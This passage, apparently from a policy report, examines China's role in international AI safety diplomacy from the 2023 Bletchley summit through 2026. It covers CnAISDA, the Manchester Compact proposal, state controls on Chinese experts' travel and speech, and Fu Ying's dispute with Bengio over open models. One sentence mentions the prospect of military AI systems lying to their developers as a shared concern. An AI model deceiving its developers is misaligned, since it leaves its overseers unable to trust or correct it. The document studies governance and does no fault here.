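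The two accounts are compatible if there was more than one closed meeting. According to the chair's summary, only "a number of countries" agreed to the testing plan with the companies, but all countries in attendance welcomed a scientific report on frontier AI, which Bengio would lead. The summary also records that digital ministers committed to working on that report. Wu may well have attended a ministers' session on the report but not the session on testing. In that case, Britain could have left him off one list and MOST could still have truthfully said that he was there.

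It is not known whether Britain offered China a place in the testing agreement. Britain had a practical reason not to, because tests can show how a model could help with a cyberattack, and governments would hesitate to share that information with a rival. Many other signatories of the declaration, including India and Brazil, were also outside the agreement. The result closely resembled the compromise that Garfinkel and Heim had described, in which China would join the main discussion and Western governments would hold smaller meetings on subjects they preferred to discuss without it.

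### Was it worth inviting China?

Sunak thought the summit had proved wrong both the critics who had opposed inviting China and those who had said Britain could never reach an agreement with it. Speaking to Elon Musk afterwards, he called China's signature "a good start". One expert in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* thought that bringing China into the discussion was perhaps the summit's biggest achievement, because global regulation could not work without it. Jeffrey Ding told Henshall that the invitation was important because China and the United States were the two main developers of frontier models.

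Drexel disagreed that the two countries were coming together. He said that the United States had "declared something close to economic war on China", and that American diplomats had found Beijing unwilling to keep shared problems, such as climate change and space debris, separate from its rivalry with Washington. He could imagine one route to cooperation, in which Chinese leaders concluded that export controls would stop them from keeping up and so might support strict international safety rules to slow the Americans down.

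Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, responded to this kind of pessimism by citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while remaining rivals. The treaty shows that rivals can cooperate on a narrow subject. But both superpowers already had nuclear weapons and wanted to keep other countries from getting them, whereas China in 2023 was behind in AI and wanted to catch up.

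Other critics cared less about China than about the summit's limited scope. Martha Bennett, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that the declaration would have no real impact on how countries regulated AI. A commentary for LSE criticised the organisers for leaving out problems such as the water that data centres consume and the treatment of workers who label training data in Kenya. Hall and Ray thought that 27 countries could agree more easily on distant risks than on present ones, such as election disinformation. If so, China conceded less by signing than it seemed to, because a government can accept that a future system might be dangerous without changing what its companies do today.

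Later assessments of the invitation were more favourable. Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged it a difficult but correct decision, reasoning that no country wants terrorists to be able to build biological weapons easily, or AI systems in its armed forces to lie to their developers. In 2025 Singer and colleagues described the inclusion of senior Chinese figures at Bletchley Park as one of several steps, including the statement on extinction risk, that led to China's own AI safety body. The summit's separate contribution is hard to measure.

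By 2026 China was also building the kind of international institution it had called for in the Initiative. At the Shanghai conference that July, Xi promoted a new organisation based in the city, which will offer countries training, infrastructure and shared models. Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos were among the founding signatories, according to The Next Web. Of these five, only Indonesia had also signed the Bletchley Declaration. The participants at GovAI's workshop had hoped that an early invitation would lead China to help write global rules. China signed the Declaration in 2023, but later set up its own organisation with a largely different group of countries.

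## China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

At the Bletchley Park summit, the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute, the first government bodies of their kind. Zeng Yi told the summit that every country should have one. Other governments soon set up their own, and the institutes began to do research and test models together. China had no equivalent body to represent it at their meetings until February 2025, when eight Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

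In a detailed study of CnAISDA published in June 2025, Singer and colleagues name Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng as important in building it. All four had dealt with foreign experts on AI by the end of 2023, so CnAISDA is a good test of whether those contacts lasted.

### Inside the science, outside the network

Chinese experts contributed to the international scientific report that Yoshua Bengio led after the summit. According to Singer and colleagues, three leading Chinese scientists helped oversee the first full edition, published in January 2025. Zeng sat on its expert advisory panel, Ya-Qin Zhang was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was on the writing team. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared shortly before India hosted the next AI summit in February 2026. The report reviews research, so working on it did not commit these experts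 or their government to any policy.

Governments were slower to include China in their own plans. Chinese representatives attended the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the Chinese company Zhipu signed voluntary safety commitments there. But China was not among the countries that agreed in Seoul to build a network of safety institutes, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States, the European Union, Singapore and Kenya. A few Chinese experts joined some sessions as individuals.

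Observers privately discussed several possible reasons for China's absence. Bureaucratic friction might have delayed a Chinese institute, or the organisers might have wanted only "like-minded" members. Chinese officials might also have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. That fear would fit Beijing's long-standing worry about being excluded from international rule-making. Nobody outside the governments involved knows which explanation is right.

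### A panel, a Party decision and rival bids

The first sign Singer and colleagues found that China might create an institute came at BAAI's conference in June 2024. During a panel on AI safety, several Chinese speakers responded to remarks by Max Tegmark by expressing enthusiasm for the idea. Tegmark had spoken at the same conference a year earlier and had shared a video panel with Tsinghua professors in 2020. This is one of the clearer cases of an old foreign contact taking part in a Chinese policy discussion, although the speakers could not commit their government to anything.

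A month later the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, which set out economic and social policy for the next five years. The plenum's decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Singer and colleagues consider this the Party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to that time. The State Council's 2017 AI plan already had a section on a very similar system, but the goal now had the backing of a higher authority.

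Party leaders did not specify which risks they meant. They listed the goal among measures on public safety problems such as pandemics and cyberattacks, while the official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official in Jiangsu province was more specific, calling in the People's Daily for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. But a provincial official's article is weaker evidence of the leaders' intentions than the explainer. The decision made AI safety a more respectable subject in China, but it didn't necessarily mean the leaders wanted an institute for catastrophic risk.

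Several groups then competed to become that institute. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and he later led the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which serves the city. A group with a similar name started in Shanghai in July. When Zeng spoke at the United Nations in September, he showed a slide presenting a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to a safety institute.

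That is also a literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA adopted five months later. DigiChina found a separate website, online by September 2024, that used the same Chinese name but listed no people or organisations. Zeng may have known of official plans, or CnAISDA's founders may have taken a name he was already using. CnAISDA's listed members included the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where Zeng is a professor, but not Beijing-AISI or the Shanghai group.

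### The launch in Paris

China sent a more senior delegation to the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 than it had sent to Bletchley Park. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended as Xi Jinping's special envoy, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, which describes the delegation as low-key.

CnAISDA introduced itself on 11 February at an official side event. The organisers' account, I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), reports that more than 60 AI specialists took part, from institutions including Oxford, Cambridge, Berkeley and Brookings. Xue chaired the event and said CnAISDA was China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and would represent China in talks with the other institutes. He presented CnAISDA as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which gave it a basis in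 official policy.

Tegmark spoke again, arguing that powerful AI systems should have to pass safety tests before release, as new medicines do. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, said that preventing loss of control depended mainly on the major countries with the most advanced technology. He thought the UN's role in this was limited, which challenged China's usual preference for working through the UN. Hu Guodong, who directs a laboratory at China's industry ministry, talked about uses of AI in farming, business and health care.

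Two of the eight members belong to the industry ministry, MIIT. They are the ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), and a support body for industry, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). The others are Tsinghua University, Peking University, BAAI, the Institute of Automation, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. CCID's inclusion surprised Singer and colleagues because it had done little international work on AI policy. CCID coordinates more than 20 industry bodies, including the semiconductor association, and also works for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support or represent the interests of AI developers.

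None of CnAISDA's member institutes belongs to MOST, which led the delegation to Bletchley Park. This is consistent with MOST losing many of its functions in the 2023 reorganisation, but it does not show which part of the government backed CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues think it could have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency.

CnAISDA did not announce a director. Its website listed ten experts but not their roles, and gave a telephone number and address at Tsinghua. Fu was not on the website, but she became CnAISDA's main public advocate, saying in the *South China Morning Post* that it had been "established with government support".

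Safety comes before development in the English name but after it in the Chinese name. Singer and colleagues suspect that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. But I-AIIG's English account of the launch uses both orders, so some of the variation may be inconsistent translation.

### The founding document

At the launch, CnAISDA presented a document in English and Chinese with six proposals:

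- The UN should be the main place for discussing AI governance, while safety institutes share their knowledge of risks and good practice.
- Countries should act together against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals.
- Scientists and governments should agree on risks and red lines, and give early warning of systems that could cause a catastrophe.
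- Laboratories, companies and governments should share information and develop safety standards together.
- Countries should set up international research networks and panels of experts to identify and assess risks.
- Leading AI countries should help others with infrastructure, training and safety testing.

The document's references to terrorists, extremists and criminals come from the Global AI Governance Initiative, as does its emphasis on the UN. Its red lines and early warnings resemble the statements from the 2024 IDAIS meetings in Beijing and Venice, probably because Yao and Xue, who helped lead CnAISDA, had taken part in those dialogues. The document is better evidence that the scientists' ideas had entered a state-supported Chinese institution than that they had entered government policy.

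In English, CnAISDA says it wants to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, but the Chinese version mentions only early warnings. A threshold is a stronger commitment because someone has to define it and measure whether a model has crossed it. The Chinese version of the scientists' statement from Ditchley Park, by contrast, was firmer than the English.

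The founders also wanted the world to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". This is hard with the open models that many Chinese companies release. In her article, Fu disputed Bengio's warnings about such models. She accepted that open models might be easier to misuse, but argued that openness makes problems easier to detect. Her argument applies better to accidental faults that developers want to fix than to a model that helps a terrorist.

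### CnAISDA and Britain's institute

Singer and colleagues concluded from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents that CnAISDA's main purpose was to represent China abroad. In June 2025, its resources were very different from those of Britain's institute, which the British government had by then renamed the AI Security Institute.

| | Britain's institute | CnAISDA in June 2025 |
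|---|---|---|
| Form | A new government organisation | A network of existing institutions, with unclear ties to the government |
| Staff | More than 100 full time | Apparently none of its own |
| Annual budget | £50 million at its creation | Apparently none of its own |
| Testing of AI models | Carries out its own tests | Leaves testing to its members |
| Work with other institutes | One of several tasks | The main task |

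Outsiders cannot check the interviews, but much of the evidence for this conclusion was public. CnAISDA launched in a foreign capital, and its website existed only in English. The study also criticises CnAISDA, which two of the study's authors, Elmgren and Guest, had reason to welcome. They had recommended in 2024 that foreign institutes work with bodies such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, as *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* summarises, and CnAISDA gave foreigners a single contact for both.

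The network let Beijing avoid choosing between rival institutions or imposing new requirements on Chinese developers, while still taking part in talks outside the UN. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations. Unlike the French and Indian institutes, CnAISDA gave prominence to catastrophic risk. China's experts had created a partner for the safety institutes just as the United States was becoming less interested; in Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

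Singer and colleagues doubted that CnAISDA would have much effect inside China. They thought the government supported CnAISDA mainly to get a place in international discussions, and that the views of CnAISDA's leaders on catastrophic risk were still in the minority among Chinese policymakers. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the government's priority was to use AI for economic growth.

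They did see some encouraging signs in April 2025, when the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and proposed systems for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. CnAISDA's leaders may have influenced this, but the session took place only two months after the launch. Several of them had been advising the government for years, so any influence could have come through those older channels.

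Company commitments are a better example of a foreign idea taking hold in China. At Seoul, AI developers had promised to set limits on risk and to act if a model approached those limits. Zhipu signed these commitments, and two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, followed around the time of the Paris summit. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works under MIIT's guidance, also wrote its own version, and 17 companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The Chinese version can't be credited to CnAISDA, because a CAICT official was already describing it at CnAISDA's launch.

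### Activity up to 2026

CnAISDA met more of its foreign counterparts at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in the summer of 2025. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary published in AI Frontiers that autumn, argued that CnAISDA still faced obstacles to turning its ambition into influence.

More than a year after its launch, CnAISDA returned to the Shanghai conference with a closed workshop on 18 July 2026. According to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026), more than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore.

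Yao opened the workshop and named three risks: misuse, loss of control over AI that works on long tasks, and the erosion of people's ability to think. He also presented a Tsinghua team's progress on safety tests and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. Xue spoke about comparing countries' AI capabilities, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scale for measuring how well developed an organisation's safety work is. The technical work presented thus came from CnAISDA's members. Participants also discussed what role AI safety institutions should have, which was apparently still undecided.

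CAICT's tests matter more directly to companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited Chinese developers to register for its first safety assessments of 2026. The invitation doesn't have the force of a legal duty, but it gives CAICT access to companies that CnAISDA has no evident power to inspect.

A separate group works on standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs it, with deputies from CAICT, a police research institute and several cybersecurity bodies. At its first meeting on 31 March 2026, Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks and to explore ways for countries to recognise one another's test results. Such recognition would be more useful to foreign institutes than another general statement, because developers would not have to repeat the same tests in every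 country.

The government has meanwhile paid more attention to the dangers that CnAISDA's founders had stressed. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had highlighted loss of control and biological risks from AI. The same month, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for China to quickly build a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The Third Plenum had set a similar goal more than two years earlier, so Chen evidently thought much of the work remained. As head of China's main intelligence agency, he may have been thinking of espionage and political stability as much as of AI escaping human control.

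Of the people involved in 2023, Yao and Xue are most clearly still central. Both spoke at the Paris launch and at the 2026 workshop. CISS, which Fu leads, co-hosted the workshop. Zeng has more of a separate base at Beijing-AISI, but he has kept his Cambridge connection. The World Internet Conference lists him and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as joint leaders of its AI safety programme. I-AIIG did not list Ya-Qin Zhang among the main speakers at either CnAISDA event, although he had co-convened the Ditchley Park meeting with Yao.

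CnAISDA is also no longer the only new body through which China discusses AI with foreigners. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xi promoted in Shanghai in July 2026, has 29 founding countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. CnAISDA may be most useful for technical discussions that officials are not equipped to have.

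### Britain's G20 proposal

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Britain wants the G20 to agree to it during its presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four aims:

- People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents.
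- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

The announcement does not name China or any other country as a party. But China belongs to the G20, so an agreement of the whole group would need its consent. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that in September Burnham had cited Britain's relations with China, the United States and the European Union as a reason it could be an "honest broker". Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both China and the United States.

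A narrower agreement is also possible. Burnham hopes to unite rich countries around common standards, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which was summarising an analysis by Politico. The Enikos headline refers to a "coalition of the willing". China could easily be outside such a coalition, as it was outside the network of safety institutes in 2024.

The compact's central principle should be easy for Beijing to accept. Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and the Governance Expert Committee, Xi and Wu Zhaohui have all used almost the same words. Independent checks would be harder. CnAISDA could discuss the design of the checks with Britain's institute, but CAICT or another body would probably have to carry them out, and Chinese companies would have to let that body examine their most advanced models.

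Burnham may have more immediate trouble with Washington. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Washington is more open to general principles. In November, the American government said that Xi and Donald Trump both wanted humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. But neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

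## How independent the Chinese experts are

Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi all have posts at state institutions, so foreigners who deal with them have reason to ask whether they speak for themselves or for the Chinese government. The answer differs from person to person and depends on who appoints them, who funds them, who must approve their travel and foreign meetings, what they may say in public, and who sets the agenda.

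### Appointments and money

The state has the most control over who leads an institution. Party officials generally run the universities, and Beijing's city and district governments direct BAAI. The science ministry created the Governance Expert Committee and could presumably replace its members. Officials have less control over Yao, who made his reputation before moving to Tsinghua.

State funding alone is weak evidence that an expert lacks independence, since many British and American scientists also rely on government grants. But Guest and colleagues doubt that the United States has any equivalent to BAAI, which they say is funded by both the central government and the city of Beijing and is also a leading developer of frontier models. Concordia AI says it takes consulting fees from companies but no government money.

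### Permission to travel and to meet foreigners

Chinese academics need permission for most formal contact with foreigners. Zhang (2022), in *Chinese governance of International Academic Exchanges*, describes a system called *shenpi* ("review and approval"). Before each activity with a foreign partner, scholars must apply to their employer's international office or sometimes to a government body. The requirement covers trips abroad, conferences, interviews with foreign media, and events in China that foreigners organise.

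In 2020, universities in different parts of the country extended the system to online events. They used almost identical language, so Zhang thinks the government probably coordinated them. Scholars had to apply 15 days before attending a webinar and three months before holding one. Registration for some events opens less than 15 days ahead, so a scholar could miss an event even if nobody refused permission.

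HRIC (2020), a human rights group, translated Peking University's version of the rules. Applicants must submit an invitation or notice that gives the meeting's theme, topics and agenda. Under the university's older travel rules, which this version extends to online meetings, groups must hand in a report and photographs within 15 days of returning. Travellers must also keep state secrets and do nothing to damage the reputation of the country or the university.

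Some employers have stricter rules. Jia Qingguo, an international relations professor at Peking University, complained about them in a 2021 proposal to China's top political advisory body. According to Zhang, Jia wrote that certain institutions made scholars bring a colleague to any meeting with a foreigner, write a detailed record afterwards, and see the same foreigner no more than twice a year. South China Morning Post's *China's restrictions on overseas academic exchanges 'could harm policy'* adds that Jia wanted to keep some approval requirements for the few scholars with access to confidential information. He thought the rules did harm when applied to everyone else, because experts who lose touch with foreigners give the government worse advice.

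Jia works in a politically sensitive discipline, and Zhang warns against treating his examples as typical. Enforcement also varies. A 1981 code of conduct forbids personal relations with foreigners, but applying it literally would have ruled out most of the academic cooperation of the past forty years. Scholars in mainland China did not see the webinar rule as a big change from existing practice, according to Times Higher Education's *Elite Chinese institution puts limits on joining foreign webinars* (2020).

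Some travel limits had little to do with foreign influence. A 2015 rule capped visits to one country at five days and delegations at six people, as part of Xi Jinping's campaign against waste and corruption. The government has also loosened its control at times. The British Council describes guidance that let universities and research institutes plan academic trips without government approval, and Zhang reports that the education ministry gave 75 leading universities partial approval powers around 2019. But university administrators may be just as cautious as ministries.

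According to Zhang, natural scientists face less political interference than scholars of politics or society, and their universities worry more about leaks of classified technology. AI safety covers both technical questions, such as how to test a model, and political ones, such as how governments should regulate models.

If Tsinghua's rules resemble Peking University's, Tsinghua knew before October 2023 that Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were going to Ditchley Park and what the meeting was about. That doesn't mean anyone approved the joint statement. Peking University's rules call for an agenda but do not mention texts a scholar might sign.

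### Stricter controls in 2026

Beijing has since tightened its control over AI specialists. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. By the end of September the restrictions also covered their spouses and children, even on short private trips, according to the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino*.

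A separate regulation on leaving and entering the country, announced in July in Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), took effect on 15 September. According to a translation by Sinocism, ministries may impose exit bans on citizens who have broken rules such as those on technology exports and may have endangered China's industrial or technological security. Song and Guan, who work at a law firm, write that nobody can lose the right to leave merely because of their job or employer. But Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore warns in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted".

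The regulation also applies to citizens whose illegal activities abroad endanger national security, who can face a ban of six months to three years after they return. HRIC (2026) notes that a provincial government can impose the ban once an embassy has verified what the person did.

These rules could change AI safety dialogues, because Chinese scientists now have a stronger legal reason to speak only in general terms about how AI systems work. Senior company researchers also now need state permission to attend meetings abroad. Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research signed the scientists' red lines in 2024, but they did so at a meeting in Beijing, which would not have required such permission.

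### Public statements and the agenda

Party members who deal with foreigners must avoid opinions that could harm China's image, according to Zhang. In 2016, the education ministry issued guidelines for judging academics partly by whether they follow the Party's narratives. Individual employers add their own rules. The Deccan Herald reports that Inner Mongolia University of Technology told its staff not to give interviews or meet "outside parties" abroad without permission.

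The limits on Chinese scholars can also change. In an American radio report published by Michigan Public (2022), an academic said that Chinese scholars could no longer discuss some seemingly nonpolitical topics with foreign colleagues. In *Beijing has impeded efforts to increase academic exchanges*, the journalist Han quotes an American official who said that China's Ministry of State Security had linked exchanges to foreign espionage, which discouraged Chinese academics from taking part.

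Chinese experts have so far been allowed to discuss catastrophic AI risk. Party newspapers printed Gao Wen's articles mentioning human extinction, and Tsinghua published the Ditchley Park statement on its website. This tolerance may not extend to subjects such as surveillance or the Party's own use of AI.

Official policy also gives scholars work to do abroad. Zhang finds that the state expects natural scientists to bring back knowledge useful to Chinese industry, and social scientists to increase China's influence on international debate. A 2015 State Council document gave think tanks a role in public diplomacy and called for simpler rules on their meetings with foreigners. Beijing therefore wanted more contact, even as it supervised it more closely.

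In a joint dialogue, foreigners help choose the topics. Tsinghua's CISS and Brookings decide theirs together, and the Ditchley Park dialogue had two Chinese and two Western conveners.

The table applies the five questions to the organizations that most of the Chinese participants in 2023 came from. The entries on foreign contacts are partly inferences from the general rules.

| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | Who approves foreign contacts | What people may say | Who sets the agenda |
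|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance Expert Committee | The science ministry, by an unpublished procedure | Budget not public; members have other jobs | Members' own employers | Joint texts follow official policy; members also speak for themselves | The ministry |
| Tsinghua University | Party officials lead the university | Mainly the state, plus some company projects | The university | Secrecy rules apply, but professors warn openly of extinction | National priorities and professors' own interests |
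| BAAI | City and district governments direct it | Central and city governments | Not public | Its leaders have signed foreign warnings about AI | Government goals for AI, including some safety work |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | The state | Mainly the state | The academy or its institutes | Secrecy rules apply, but Zeng has questioned open release | National science plans and scientists' own projects |
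| Concordia AI | Its founder | Clients, and possibly others | No known employer rule | No known clearance, but it needs official tolerance | Its own staff, within what clients and officials accept |

Concordia AI is formally the most independent of the five, but it isn't necessarily the freest to speak, because a small organisation with no state sponsor has little protection if it offends someone in power. Yao, whom Xi has publicly praised, can probably be blunt with less risk.

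### Why a sceptic might distrust the dialogues

A sceptic can accept that Yao and Zeng are sincere and still distrust what foreigners learn from them. The state can shape what foreigners hear without writing anyone's speech. It influences who leads the institutions, who sits on the advisory committees and whose trips go ahead, so foreigners mostly meet experts whose views already suit it. Foreigners therefore can't tell from the experts' warnings whether Beijing shares the concern or merely finds it convenient.

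These experts also explain Chinese policy as part of their work, so foreigners may mistake a description by someone who helped write the policy, such as Xue, for an outside assessment.

Officials may also clear statements in advance. Bill Drexel suggested to Henshall that they may have cleared the October 2023 paper on AI risks. The approval system makes his suspicion more plausible, because employers learn the subject of a meeting beforehand and may get a report afterwards. The system can also make the exchange unequal, since a Western scientist's remarks may reach a Chinese ministry in writing, while the Chinese scientist has to avoid saying anything an official might later call a secret.

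China also stood to gain from a slowdown in 2023, because its developers could have used the time to catch up.

Talk of shared danger can also be used to argue against export controls. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) names three levels of concern about AI safety: the risks of today's applications, the risks of future systems, and "geopolitical interference". She blames American efforts to block China's technology for damaging the atmosphere for cooperation. By this reasoning, limits on chip sales are a safety problem. Chinese officials had already raised AI safety and export controls together at the government talks on AI in Geneva in 2024.

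### Experts who went further than officials

The experts' warnings often differ from the priorities of state bodies, which suggests that they do more than carry official messages. Yao, for example, said in 2024 that people would be eliminated if they did nothing about AI. The industry ministry's think tank, CAICT, was much calmer in a November 2025 report on AI safety, which ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, CAICT rated the severity of losing control of AGI as very high but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it thought such a loss unlikely in the near term. It ranked data leaks from chatbots in certain industries higher.

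Yao and CAICT do not strictly contradict each other, since a disaster can be both terrible and distant, but Yao's view and CAICT's ranking would lead a government to spend its money differently. CAICT does not make policy, and by September 2026 China's AI regulator had given loss of control more prominence, so Yao may have been more ahead of official opinion than opposed to it.

Two CAICT staff members signed the scientists' Shanghai statement in July 2025. Four months later, CAICT ranked loss of control below data leaks. People at state bodies can evidently sign such warnings without committing their institution. The signatures are therefore more likely to reflect personal views and less likely to predict policy.

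*AI Safety in China* describes two similar cases from the same period. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led a report for the World Internet Conference that warned of risks to "even human survival" and proposed international procedures for suspending dangerous experiments. China's internet regulator organises the conference, but the official summaries of its opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address AI safety. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wanted the State Council to be able to suspend work on AI that threatens human existence, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagreed about whether the country needed a comprehensive AI law.

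The rules the scientists proposed would have bound Chinese developers too, and in Venice in 2024 they called for research on ways to verify safety claims. These demands do not fit well with the idea that the scientists were trying to gain time for China, because anyone hoping that China would promise restraint and then cheat had little reason to ask for verification. But the signatories could endorse strict rules without doing China much harm as long as no government adopted them.

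The experts' closeness to the state also helps, because officials are more likely to hear what the experts learn from foreigners. Guest and colleagues note that Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs, but such networks of experts still seem to have helped arms control. Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's leaders are genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk, and that ideas about AI safety spread best when they complement national interests.

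Official ties make an expert useful for passing on messages, but not necessarily for finding out what the government thinks. A Western government that wants Beijing to hear a proposal should value Xue's advisory posts. To learn how seriously Chinese officials take loss of control, it would do better to look at what they fund and what they require companies to test. In Pekingnology's *Jia Qingguo calls on Beijing to relax control to encourage non-govt efforts*, Jia argues that China itself would benefit if Beijing gave people outside government more room to tell the country's story, presumably because foreigners discount official voices.

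### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio in Paris

Warnings about losing control of AI are a poor test of whether an expert is independent of the government, because since 2023 China's official position has also been that humans must keep control. An expert's view on open models is a better test. Chinese companies favour releasing them, and at Bletchley Park Wu Zhaohui asked other countries for more open release, but many safety researchers fear that people could misuse a very capable open model. Someone speaking for the government would probably defend open release, while an expert worried mainly about catastrophe would probably hesitate to do so.

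Fu and Bengio argued about it on 10 February 2025, at a forum that the Tony Blair Institute held alongside the Paris summit. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, Fu thanked Bengio for his "very, very long" international report on AI safety and said she had not finished reading the Chinese translation, which was about 400 pages.

She argued that open models offer "better opportunities to detect and solve problems" and that the big American companies' lack of transparency made people nervous. Bengio replied that open release also let criminals misuse the technology, but conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT, whose code OpenAI has not shared.

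Much of what Fu said fits the sceptics' account. Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) says she presented the case for open models as the view of China's academics and companies, and linked it to a Chinese belief in developing AI for people's benefit. She cited the 2017 AI plan, the Global AI Governance Initiative and a China-led UN resolution, and criticised no Chinese policy. Xinhua's *Ex-Chinese diplomat* (2025) reported that she complained about American technology blockades. China Daily's *Cooperation key to global AI development* (2025) reported that, two days after the panel, she led a group of Chinese scholars who answered French media's questions about China's relations with the United States and Europe. Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* called her "a representative of China", although she no longer held a post in the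 foreign ministry.

Some of her other remarks sound less like an official script. The BBC quotes her as saying that the Chinese move faster than the West "but it's full of problems". Her article and her centre's summary use the blander phrase "risks and challenges". She also recalled telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that if countries used advanced AI against each other, the machines were "more likely to gain the upper hand". She was recalling the conversation six years later, but Brian Tse reported in 2019 that she spoke of AI as a threat to humankind, so she was probably raising the subject well before it appeared in Xi's Initiative.

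Fu's defence of open models may also be sincere. Meta took the same side in 2023, and Bengio granted part of her argument. Chinese policy experts have also debated open and closed models publicly, at a Beijing panel that Bit Wise translated in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* But in 2024 Fu had signed the scientists' red lines, one of which would rule out any model that substantially helps people design weapons of mass destruction. Her article did not address open models with that ability, which are the hardest case for her position.

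The exchange supports the sceptics' view of Fu more than their view of the scientists. Zeng had publicly questioned open release at Bletchley Park, and the Chinese signatories at Ditchley Park had asked governments to register even open copies of powerful models. Fu stayed closer to official policy than the computer scientists did, which is unsurprising for a career diplomat whose centre works on security. A statement by any of them that departs from that policy is better evidence of a personal view than one that repeats it.

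### Pressures on Western participants

Western participants are not fully independent either. The OpenAI and Anthropic staff at the Geneva talks worked for companies with commercial interests in how governments regulate AI. FAR AI, which organised the Ditchley Park meeting, had received a large grant from Open Philanthropy, and a funder's priorities can influence which risks participants discuss. Some Western signatories, such as Sana Khareghani, had worked for governments.

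Western governments can make contact with China risky for their own citizens. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which has since ended, led to several failed prosecutions of academics. CFR, the American think tank, says the initiative left lasting concerns among scholars, and that former American officials are now discouraged from engaging with China. Zhang says cancelled visas and FBI investigations also made scholars in China wary of the United States.

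The comparison fails when an expert openly disagrees with the government. A Western scientist who falls out with a company or a ministry can usually find another employer, talk to the press or go to court. In China, the state backs most comparable employers and controls the border, and an expert is unlikely to get help from independent courts or newspapers. Jia publicly criticised the rules on foreign contacts, but he did so through an official advisory body and argued that looser rules would serve the state's own aims.

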